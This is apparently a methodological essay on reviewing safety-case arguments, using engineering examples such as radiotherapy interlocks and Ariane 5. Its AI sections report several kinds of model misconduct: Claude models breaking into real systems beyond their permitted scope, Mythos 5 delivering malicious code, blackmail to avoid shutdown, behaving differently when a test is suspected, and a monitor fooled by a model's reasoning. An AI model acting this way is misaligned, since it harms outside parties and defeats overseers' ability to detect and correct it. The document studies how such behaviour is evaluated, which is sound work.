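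Some developers do look hard for a problem before reporting that they found none. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking. Eric Wallace and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this version still did worse than o3, a model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk level. The negative finding is much stronger because the researchers tried to produce the opposite result, although outsiders may since have found better training methods.

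If evaluators cannot rule an ability out, the important question is which error is worse. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the company's threshold for help with biological and other weapons, but it could not clearly rule this out, so it applied the stricter safeguards. This is the reasoning in Walton's gun example, with the inference worded as Hinton recommends.

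### Anthropic's searches of its own records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's longer assessment, published in September, is a useful record of what several searches found and missed.

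Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. When Anthropic later built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The audits tested the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities, but their clean result had the same weakness as one from a capability evaluation with poor elicitation.

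The July search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident because the transcripts that contained it were not in the set. The search therefore failed Cummings's completeness condition. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found all four known incidents and no others as severe.

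Finding the four known incidents again tests the search in the way that planted cracks test an inspection, but four is a small number. A search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. The detection rate could also vary with the type of incident. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A reviewer would therefore want to know whether Claude saw the models' reasoning when it reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts.

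The September assessment also says that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions" in the four incidents. Elsewhere it says that Anthropic found no evidence of attempts to evade oversight. The first statement goes beyond reporting what a search found and concludes that no concealment was attempted, so the reviewer should ask how likely the search was to detect concealment.

It seems very likely that Anthropic would have found visible acts, such as deleting a log or disguising an account, if there had been any. The transcripts record the models' actions, and Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth, though it had made only a preliminary assessment of the fourth. Hidden intentions are harder to find. Anthropic looked for them mainly by reading the models' actions and written reasoning, and it acknowledges that models do not always write down everything they are thinking.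 It had already corrected one conclusion drawn this way. In July it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic then reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity, and decided that it should not have made such a strong claim based on what Claude said it believed.

In follow-up questioning, Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its responses. This is some evidence that it adjusted its answers to its audience. Adjusting answers is different from hiding evidence during the attack, but it makes the model's own account a weaker basis for ruling out concealment.

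The finding also does not extend far beyond these incidents. There were seven runs, so the exact 95% upper bound on the rate of concealment is 35% (the 3/n approximation is too rough for so few trials). Even if the search was certain to detect any concealment and the runs were independent, the record is compatible with a model that conceals its actions in one in three such runs. Claude attacked the same target in the same evaluation in four of the seven runs, which weakens the evidence further. A safety case could cite Anthropic's finding to describe what happened in these incidents, but it would need many more runs to support a claim that Claude does not hide its actions.

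## Steps from test behaviour to an underlying property

A developer gives an AI model 100 chances to lie, finds that it tells the truth in 95 of them, and concludes that the model is honest. The reviewer should ask what else could have produced the same result, because the model did something that needs explaining. This differs from a search that finds no problem, where the reviewer mainly asks how likely the search was to detect one.

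### Argument from sign and abductive argument

An argument from sign, such as the earlier one from tracks to a bear, has a premise that the observation usually goes with the property. An abductive argument, or inference to the best explanation, has no such premise. Walton's version runs:

- F is a finding or a set of facts.
- E is a satisfactory explanation of F.
- No alternative explanation offered so far is as satisfactory as E.
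- Therefore E is plausible as a hypothesis.

John and Susan Josephson, in *Abductive Inference* (1994), listed what the strength of such an argument depends on. Put as questions, their criteria are:

1. How good is the explanation in itself?
2. How decisively does it beat the alternatives?
3. How reliable are the data?
4. How thorough was the search for alternatives?
5. What would a mistake cost, and could the developer gather more evidence before deciding?

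Walton's four questions cover many of the same points but leave out the reliability of the data. Walton and co-authors sometimes used "abductive" for presumptive arguments in general. Lumer objects that abduction is one particular type of inference. The narrow sense suits reviewers better because these questions only make sense when an argument explains something.

The choice between argument from sign and abductive argument depends on whether anyone has checked the property independently. If engineers record the vibration of 500 bearings and then cut them open, they can count how often a certain hum went with a crack. Inferring a crack from the same hum in another bearing is then an argument from sign. Nobody has a similar count for honesty in AI models, because we can't yet open a model and see whether it is honest, so the step from a test score to honesty is better treated as abductive.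 A reviewer who is unsure can also choose the abductive label, since its critical questions focus more on rival explanations.

### Finding the rivals

*Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, a NASA memorandum by McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023), suggests finding these rivals by imagining a smart, well-informed opponent who accepts the observation but denies the conclusion, and asking what else that person might believe. For example, someone sees a rock on the floor beyond a broken window and concludes that a rock broke it. The opponent might believe that the rock was already there, or that something else nearby hit the glass. An arguer who disagrees with these beliefs should state the contrary beliefs as premises.

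For the honesty test, the opponent might believe that the model recognised the test, that the questions gave it no reason to lie, or that the grader counted evasive answers as truthful. The developer's argument needs a premise against each of these possibilities.

### A pass that hardly counts

A rival matters most when it predicts the result almost as well as the developer's explanation does. The likelihood ratio measures this:

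likelihood ratio = P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

The odds on a claim after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that a model is well aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as its developers intend and respects the limits they set. If a well-aligned model passes an honesty test 95% of the time, and a badly aligned model that recognises the test passes 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds of alignment by 0.95/0.90, or only about 1.06. Someone who was 50% confident in the claim before the test should be about 51% confident after a pass.

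A failure would be more informative than a pass. The well-aligned model fails 5% of the time and the badly aligned one 10%, so a failure halves the odds that the model is well aligned, lowering the probability from 50% to 33%.

The value of a pass depends heavily on how often a badly aligned model recognises the test. Suppose it passes only 30% of the time when it doesn't:

| How often the badly aligned model recognises the test | Its overall pass rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief in alignment, starting from 50% |
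|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 3.17 | 76% |
| Half the time | 60% | 1.58 | 61% |
| 90% of the time | 84% | 1.13 | 53% |
| Always | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |

Ten independent passes at a ratio of 1.06 would raise a probability of 50% only to 63%. The real increase is likely to be smaller, because a model that recognises one test in a set will probably recognise the others too.

McCardel and colleagues advise readers to doubt any precise figure for the strength of evidence. They cite the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's "tuxedo fallacy", the mistake of treating real decisions as if they had the known odds of a casino. Nobody knows the true pass rate of badly aligned models, so a safety case should not present a ratio like 1.06 as a measurement. The calculation is still useful because it draws attention to the denominator, which is how often a badly aligned model would pass. A developer who reports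 only that a model passed has given no information about that rate.

### Models that recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

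OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* relays Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The rate was higher in scenarios about shutdown and high autonomy, where a safety case would most need a reliable result.

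Recognising a test need not change a model's behaviour, so researchers have to check separately whether it does. Bronson Schoen and colleagues checked this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, the model also wrote more often that it might be in a test. The researchers then edited the statements about testing in its reasoning and let it continue. Covert actions became less common when the edited reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more common when it ruled that out. Recognition therefore accounted for some of the good behaviour, though not necessarily most of it.

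### The UK study of newer Claude models

In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

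*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026), AISI's study of the incident, tested whether other models would do the same. It used 100 simulated security exercises, in which another AI model wrote the replies to the tested model. Each run began with a record of failed attempts on the permitted target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Among newer Claude models, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

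A developer might write, "Opus 5.5 delivered no attacks in 300 runs, so it respects the limits of its task." Treated as a search that found nothing, the record gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the chance of an attack per run, or somewhat more because the runs repeated 100 scenarios three times each. That bound applies only to runs like these. The abductive questions raise a further doubt, because the newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, which could also explain the lack of attacks.

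The table lists rival explanations for the newer models' restraint. The last two are possibilities that a reviewer could add.

| Rival explanation | What the study found | Experiment to separate it from better alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The models recognised an alignment test and held back | Mythos 5 raised this possibility in 2% of runs, and newer Claude models did so far more often | Change only the signs of testing, or what the model's reasoning says about them, and compare attack rates |
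| They noticed that the environment was simulated | Claude models said that tool results were fabricated in under 10% of runs | Replace the AI-written replies with real software on an isolated network |
| They could not carry out the attack | When newer Claude models stopped, they mainly cited scope or harm | Provide working accounts and access so that an attack is easy |
| They learned to avoid this kind of attack but not others | AISI lacked detailed information about training | Test a different temptation, such as altering a colleague's records to finish an accounting task |
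| The grader missed some attacks | Claude Opus 5 classified the results | Have people grade a sample without knowing which model produced each run |

Inability is unlikely to explain why the newer Claude models delivered no attacks. It is a more plausible explanation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also delivered none, because in its reasoning it mainly cited practical barriers. Two models can therefore both score zero for different reasons. A model that notices a simulation may also still attempt an attack. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, yet it tried to deliver an attack in 32%.

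Test recognition is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the newer models' lower attack rates to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether training or test awareness explains the improvement. AISI itself says it cannot tell from its data which explanation is right.

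Both explanations could be partly right, since a model can become better aligned and better at spotting tests at the same time. Reading the models' reasoning will not distinguish between them, because a model may notice a test without writing that down. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but reasoning that doesn't mention a test is still weak evidence that the model didn't notice one.

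The first experiment in the table would better distinguish improved alignment from test recognition. Improved alignment would be the better explanation if Opus 5.5 still held back when it took the exercise for real work, whereas test recognition would be if its attack rate rose towards 60%. Whether training caused any improvement in alignment is a separate question. Until someone runs that experiment, a safety case can report the result in these simulations but should not conclude that the model respects its limits in general.

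The study also found that Mythos 5's correct answers about harm were a poor sign of what it would do. The researchers started from the record of the July incident, just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the software's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue, and in others they asked it about the situation. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 in place, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25.

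Bad behaviour in a simulation deserves more weight than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model claims to be in a simulation. That claim is not a sufficient reason to dismiss the behaviour, because Mythos 5 made the same claim about a real target in July.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they are named for

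A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Many are named after a property, such as "reasoning" or "honesty", so a developer can go from the score to a claim about the property without seeming to make an inference. In psychology, a test's "construct validity" is how well it measures the property it is meant to.

For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare results, and many benchmarks aimed to measure properties with no agreed definition. A reviewer should therefore check how a benchmark's creators defined the property before accepting the property's name in a safety case.

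Tests of honesty show how much the definition of a property matters. Some tests that developers cite as evidence of honesty check whether a model's answers are true, but a model can score well on these by knowing a lot. Richard Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark (2025) to remove that rival explanation. They ask a model neutrally what it believes, then pressure it to say something else, and count it as lying if it contradicts its stated belief. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest. A rising score on an accuracy test would therefore be weak evidence that models are becoming more honest. MASK does not remove the other rival explanation, that a model recognises the test. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) makes a similar criticism of tests of whether models can spot bad arguments.

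### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised a general objection to abductive arguments in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Comparing explanations shows only which is the best of those people have thought of, and that one may be "the best of a bad lot". To believe it, one must also believe that the true explanation is probably among those compared, and the comparison gives no reason to think so.

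For example, Anthropic explained its own incidents by saying that Claude believed the targets were simulated. That explanation, since corrected, might well have been accepted if the only alternative had been deliberate malice. Järviniemi and colleagues propose another explanation for Claude's behaviour in AISI's incident, "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish its task.

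The researchers also tested this explanation against rivals. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI persona because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Human programmers who use Claude also have such files, so the file isn't evidence either way. Poor reasoning could explain mistakes like this, but less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them, and all the mistakes the researchers found were in favour of the target being simulated. New evidence could explain why Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as an attack went on. But when Opus 5 assessed what Mythos 5 had observed in 25 runs, it found net evidence for a link between the maintainer and the exercise in only one run, and evidence against a link in 18.

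One reply to van Fraassen is Peter Lipton's *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993), which argues that scientists can rank explanations reliably only if their background theories are mostly true. Scientists chose those theories by ranking the explanations they had thought of, so they must also be able to think of true ones. This reply is somewhat convincing for metal fatigue, where engineers have a century of tested theory, but much less so for the motives of AI models.

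Jonah Schupbach replied in 2014 that a poor list of candidate explanations is no more an objection to the scheme than a false premise is to deduction, because the fault is in what goes into the inference. A reviewer still has to find out whether the list is poor, and can do so by asking the Josephsons' fourth question, about the search for alternatives.

A reviewer can also allow for an explanation that nobody has listed. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the right explanation isn't on the list, and a 90% chance that it is better alignment if it is on the list. The overall chance that better alignment is right is then 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. The 30% is a guess, but leaving it out is the same as assuming zero. Someone outside the developer's team could reduce it by writing a list of rival explanations before seeing the developer's own.

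## Steps that claim a safeguard prevents a hazard

A radiotherapy machine has an interlock, a device that cuts off the beam when its intensity passes a set limit. The developer reports that no patient has received an overdose and concludes that the interlock prevents overdoses. (Yuan and Kelly introduce safety arguments with much the same example.) The absence of reported overdoses does not show that the interlock prevented them, so the reviewer has to examine that causal claim as well as the search that found no overdoses.

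### Two causal schemes

In Walton's argument from cause to effect, the arguer applies a causal rule to a particular case:

- Generally, if A occurs, then B will occur.
- In this case, A occurs.
- Therefore B will occur.

Here the rule is that the interlock stops any beam above the limit. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), which covers generating such questions automatically, takes two questions for this scheme from Walton's catalogue. The first is how strong that generalisation is, and the second is whether other factors in this case could interfere. For example, a technician might have bypassed the interlock during a repair and forgotten to reconnect it. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), which describes the winning system in a competition to generate critical questions, also includes the question of whether the causal link rests only on a correlation.

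If it does, the reviewer needs a second scheme, the argument from correlation to cause. Demollin (2021), in *The argument from correlation to cause in science communication*, quotes Walton's version, which has one premise: there is a positive correlation between A and B, therefore A causes B. Suppose hospitals with the interlock had two overdoses last year, while the same number of hospitals without it had four. Demollin's critical questions, adapted to this case, include:

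- Could the difference be chance? If the interlock did nothing, six overdoses would still split at least this favourably about 34% of the time.
- Could a third factor explain both? Richer hospitals may have bought the interlock and also employed more physicists to check each dose.
- Could the direction be reversed? The maker may have offered the interlock first to hospitals with good safety records.
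- Are there exceptions? The interlock may work in only one of the machine's two beam modes.

Demollin considers the third factor one of the hardest possibilities to exclude. The direction of causation is sometimes obvious, as with wind and windmills. It needs more care with safeguards, because managers often buy them after an accident, which can make a good safeguard look harmful.

Reviewers should also watch for the word "linked". Demollin cites the philosopher Trudy Govier, who noticed that writers use it to suggest a cause without having to argue for one. In Demollin's example, researchers found that frequent Facebook use was "robustly linked" with less grey matter in one part of the brain. They said they could not tell which led to the other, but a news site reported that Facebook addiction causes the loss.

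*Correlation and causality* (2011), a conference paper, proposes treating causal and correlational arguments as equivalent, partly to simplify the theory. This may work for forecasting, but not for arguing that a safeguard prevents a hazard, because a developer fits a safeguard to change what happens. A falling barometer reading helps forecast a storm but doesn't cause it, so changing the reading would not prevent the storm.

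### What would have happened without the safeguard

Neither scheme has a critical question directly about what would have happened without the safeguard. Demollin comes close with an optional premise that A is a necessary cause of B, meaning B does not occur without A. For the interlock, this premise would be that patients would have received overdoses without it.

Suppose the record covers 1,000 treatments, and that without an interlock the beam would become too intense once in 10,000 treatments. A machine with no interlock would have a 90% chance of the same clean record. The developer should instead count the occasions when the beam passed the limit and the interlock had to act. Success on all 12 such occasions would be real evidence that the interlock works, but the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would still be 22%.

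The machine may be safe today either way, as a developer might point out. But if a software update makes the beam less stable, patients will depend on an interlock that has rarely been needed.

### Why one list of fallacies leaves out causes

Greenwell and colleagues' 2006 list of fallacies in safety arguments leaves out most causal fallacies, including reversed causation and *post hoc* reasoning (assuming that an earlier event caused a later one). They reasoned that safety arguments rarely try to establish causal relationships, except by inferring them from correlations. They kept an entry for that exception, called "Correlation Implies Causation".

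This seems odd, because safety cases contain many claims that a mitigation controls a hazard. A developer who addresses the insulin pump's eight hazards needs at least eight such claims. Safety standards that prescribe a development process also assume that following the process makes software safe. Yuan and Kelly say that nobody can demonstrate such a direct causal relationship.

ICAR's *CAUSAL argumentation*, an entry in an online dictionary of argumentation, distinguishes arguments that establish a causal link from arguments that assume one and reason from it. This distinction may explain the mismatch. Developers mostly assume the link, writing that the interlock controls the overdose hazard and moving on to the next. Greenwell and colleagues may therefore be right about what safety cases contain. But a link that nobody has argued for needs more attention from a reviewer, so the exclusion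 was a mistake in a list meant for reviewers.

An example from Greenwell and colleagues supports this. A safety case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe relied partly on flight crew training. It included four premises for the claim that there was enough evidence that the training design was valid, but three of them stated only that the developers had specified some aspect of the programme. Greenwell and colleagues rightly objected that these premises did not support the claim. A reviewer using a causal question would also ask what crews do differently after the training.

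The list also omits "regression", presumably the mistake of crediting a remedy for an improvement that was only a return to normal. Suppose 100 hospitals average two minor dose errors a year each, and managers install an interlock at every hospital that had five or more in the past year. By chance alone, about five hospitals will have had that many, with an average of 5.4 errors. The next year they will average two again, a fall of 63%, even if the interlock does nothing. Safeguards often follow a bad year, so reviewers should check for this mistake whenever a developer compares accidents before and after a safeguard was introduced.

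### Which evidence answers which question

| Evidence | Question it answers best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the safeguard on a test rig or in a simulation | What would happen without it? | The rig may not reproduce the real hazard |
| Randomised comparison | Does a third factor or reversed direction explain the difference? | Rare accidents require enormous trials |
| Field data | What interferes in real use, and where are the exceptions? | Users with the safeguard may differ from those without it |

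Choosing at random which hospitals get the interlock prevents their wealth and past safety records from influencing the choice. But if the interlock halves a rate of one overdose in 10,000 treatments, the expected result with 100,000 treatments in each group is ten overdoses without the interlock and five with it. Even if the interlock had no effect, 15 overdoses would split at least that favourably about 15% of the time. Engineers can get an answer sooner by studying a more common event, such as a surge in the beam, but they then also need to argue that fewer surges mean fewer overdoses.

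When the available evidence cannot isolate the safeguard's effect, Chang and Chang recommend deferring the claim and stating bounds. For example, a developer who cannot separate the effect of the interlock from that of the extra physicists could say only that the interlock prevents between none and half of overdoses, assuming that neither measure does any harm.

### Safeguards that fail together

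A fault tree is a causal model of a hazard. An analyst who joins two failures with an "and" gate is claiming that the hazard occurs only when both happen, so that preventing either failure would prevent the hazard. Analysts usually multiply the two probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent. Yuan and Kelly's question about independent root causes therefore repeats the third-factor question of whether anything could make both safeguards fail.

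Suppose a machine has two interlocks that each fail on 1% of demands. If their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01). The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s, allows for shared causes. If each interlock fails with probability q, and a share β of its failures come from a cause that disables both, then

P(both fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

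With β at 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about once in 925 demands. Joint failures are nearly 11 times as common as they would be if the interlocks failed independently, and the shared cause accounts for 93% of them. A third interlock with the same weakness would reduce joint failures only to about once in 1,000 demands, rather than the once in a million expected under independence, so the developer would do better to find and remove the shared cause.

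Yuan and Kelly give an example in which a fault tree puts a failure probability at 0.00013 and the developer claims that it is below 0.001. If the tree's figure came from multiplying two equal probabilities, each would be about 1.1%. A β of 0.1 would then raise the result to about 0.00125, which is above the claimed limit. (The example also gives a probability of failure on demand "per annum", so a reviewer should first ask whether the number is per demand or per year.)

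Their fourth question about fault trees is whether historical evidence agrees with the result, because a tree built from components can miss system-level effects. By the 3/n bound, ruling out a joint failure rate of once in 925 demands takes about 2,800 demands without a joint failure, and supporting a rate of once in 10,000 takes 30,000.

Yuan and Kelly's two questions about redundancy also concern shared causes, namely a wrong specification or a common design. The backup software on the Ariane 5 rocket was a copy of the main software and behaved identically. Yuan and Kelly recommend using different manufacturers or development teams, with different programming languages, platforms and algorithms. This should lower β but will not bring it to zero, because separate teams still make some of the same mistakes.

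Differences in design also don't prevent failures whose causes lie outside the design. Yuan and Kelly illustrate redundancy with an insulin pump that has spare batteries. The developer concludes that an exhausted battery is unlikely to cause a power failure. But if the patient forgets to charge the batteries, both will be flat even if they are different makes.

Safeguards on AI models can also fail from a shared cause. In the worst of Anthropic's incidents, a monitor missed nearly all of Claude Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's assessment that the target was simulated. A safety case that multiplied the failure rate of the model's training by that of the monitor would have badly underestimated the risk.

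### Training as a safeguard

AI developers often cite training as the reason a model will not misbehave. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report experiments at Anthropic that put this kind of claim to the test. Models from the Claude 4 family had sometimes taken harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it then misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of one.)

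| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples like the test, in which the AI resists temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of those, with 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma, with 3 million tokens | About 1% |

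The first row contains the answer to the counterfactual question. A third factor is also less of a worry than in the hospital comparison, because the researchers decided what training each model received. The sets of examples differed in size, but the results were similar when the researchers repeated some comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set.

Kutasov and colleagues also removed parts of the safeguard. They had produced the advice conversations in several steps. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% without that step, but only 2%, within the margin of error, without an earlier step that improved the users' questions. The rewriting therefore accounts for most of the effect.

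Researchers also tried a different method, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs before its usual chat training. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. To check whether later training would interfere with the improvement, they put several versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and found that the benefit lasted. They also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

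The most important result for reviewers is that training on cases like the test lowered misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. The model trained on advice conversations did better on an older version of the audits, even though those conversations don't much resemble the test.

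The researchers tried many sets of training examples and picked out the best by their test scores, so those scores may be slightly inflated. The separate audits also help with this problem.

These experiments support a causal claim about particular kinds of training, but field results for Anthropic's later models are harder to interpret. From Opus 4.5 onwards, the company combined these methods with other changes to training, so it is unclear how much any one method contributed to those models' better behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why some of the methods work, and that a score of 0% on their tests does not guarantee safety in every situation.

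Later work from Anthropic gives mixed evidence on whether alignment training generalizes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers could already measure these problems well, so the result is compatible with Lindsey's more general judgement.

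Training can therefore carry over to new situations, but a reviewer should not assume that it has. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, the largest set of test-like examples and the advice conversations each reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, and only the separate audits showed which training had worked more widely. A developer who cites training as a safeguard should report results from tests that nobody used to design or select the training.

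## Steps that carry a safety argument over from an earlier system

Most new systems are modified versions of older ones, so developers often reuse part of the older system's safety argument. Reusing it adds an inference from what was true of the old system to what is true of the new one. Yuan and Kelly name "argument from component reuse" as a scheme that could be added to their ten, but don't write it out. A reviewer can assemble most of it from three existing schemes.

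### Analogy, precedent and historical data

Walton gives the basic scheme for argument from analogy:

- Generally, case C1 is similar to case C2.
- A is true in case C1.
- Therefore A is true in case C2.

Suppose a plant replaces a pressure relief valve with the maker's next model because the old one gave no trouble for ten years. Walton's first critical question is whether the two cases differ in a way that undermines the similarity. For example, the new valve might have a rubber seal where the old one had metal. The second question is whether the conclusion about the first case is right. The old valve may have given no trouble only because it never had to open. The third question is whether some other case is also similar to the first but calls for a different conclusion. If another plant installed a different successor to the old valve and that successor jammed, the developer has to explain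 why this one will do better.

An argument from precedent also relies on an authority's earlier decision. For example, the regulator accepted the old valve, so it should accept the new one. The reviewer can ask the same three questions, as well as whether the regulator's reasons apply to the new valve and whether the rules have changed since then.

Precedents can form long chains. The US Food and Drug Administration clears many medical devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, which may have been cleared the same way. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ancestry of a recalled metal-on-metal hip implant and found 95 earlier devices. Small differences add up along the chain. If each of ten successive models is 4% heavier than the one before, the last is 42% heavier than the first. A reviewer should therefore compare a new system with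 the last fully tested version, which may not be its immediate predecessor.

An argument from historical data, one of Yuan and Kelly's ten schemes, predicts a system's future from its own record. But a system can change over time, and an aircraft with 30 years of wear and new equipment may differ from the same aircraft in its early years as much as two models of valve differ from each other.

### What makes a similarity relevant

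Any two systems have countless similarities and differences. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two conditions for picking out the ones that matter. First, the arguer must state how the shared features are connected with the outcome in the old case, for example by causing it. Second, there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, so the new case can't lack anything essential to it. A similarity is relevant if it is part of the connection, and a difference is serious if it could prevent the connection from holding.

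Outward resemblance can mislead in both directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes engineers who predict stresses in a planned structure by building a fluid model. Water and steel look nothing alike, but similar equations govern the flow of an ideal fluid and the twisting of a solid. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, give an example of a faulty analogy between two drones. It concludes that a quadrotor will complete a mission in some environment because a fixed-wing drone did, but the fixed-wing drone's wings carried its weight, while a quadrotor has to use battery power to stay up.

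Some philosophers doubt that any general account of analogy can work. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, discusses John Norton's view that each analogy is supported by a particular local fact rather than a formal pattern. Whether or not Norton is right, reviewers can ask the developer to write down the fact that explains the old system's good record, and check whether it is still true of the new system.

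### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to guidance software that was practically the same as Ariane 4's.

The Ariane 5 software included a function that aligned the guidance unit before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let operators restart the countdown quickly if it stopped at the last moment, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the function, but the engineers kept it for commonality, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

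The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that limit. The guidance unit then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same code and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

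The implied argument was that the unit had worked on Ariane 4, and Ariane 5 used almost the same unit, so it would work on Ariane 5. Both premises were true. But the unit had worked on Ariane 4 partly because that rocket's early trajectory could not push the number past the limit, and Ariane 5 had a different trajectory. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have helped the argument, because a bound calculated from failure-free operation applies only under the conditions of that operation.

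The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that could cause it and protected four. To limit the computer's workload, they left the other three unprotected, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The source code contained no direct justification for that decision, so outside reviewers were unlikely to notice the assumption. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

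The Ariane 5 project used software models instead of the real guidance units in its system simulations, partly because it considered the units already qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated them. It also found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. A reviewer who asked how Ariane 5's flight would differ from Ariane 4's could have requested that test.

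Yuan and Kelly suggest that asking a different question, whether the replicas had different designs, might have prevented the loss. This is less convincing, because a second team would probably have received the same specification, which omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory and included the instruction to shut down after an error.

### Nimrod and hazard H73

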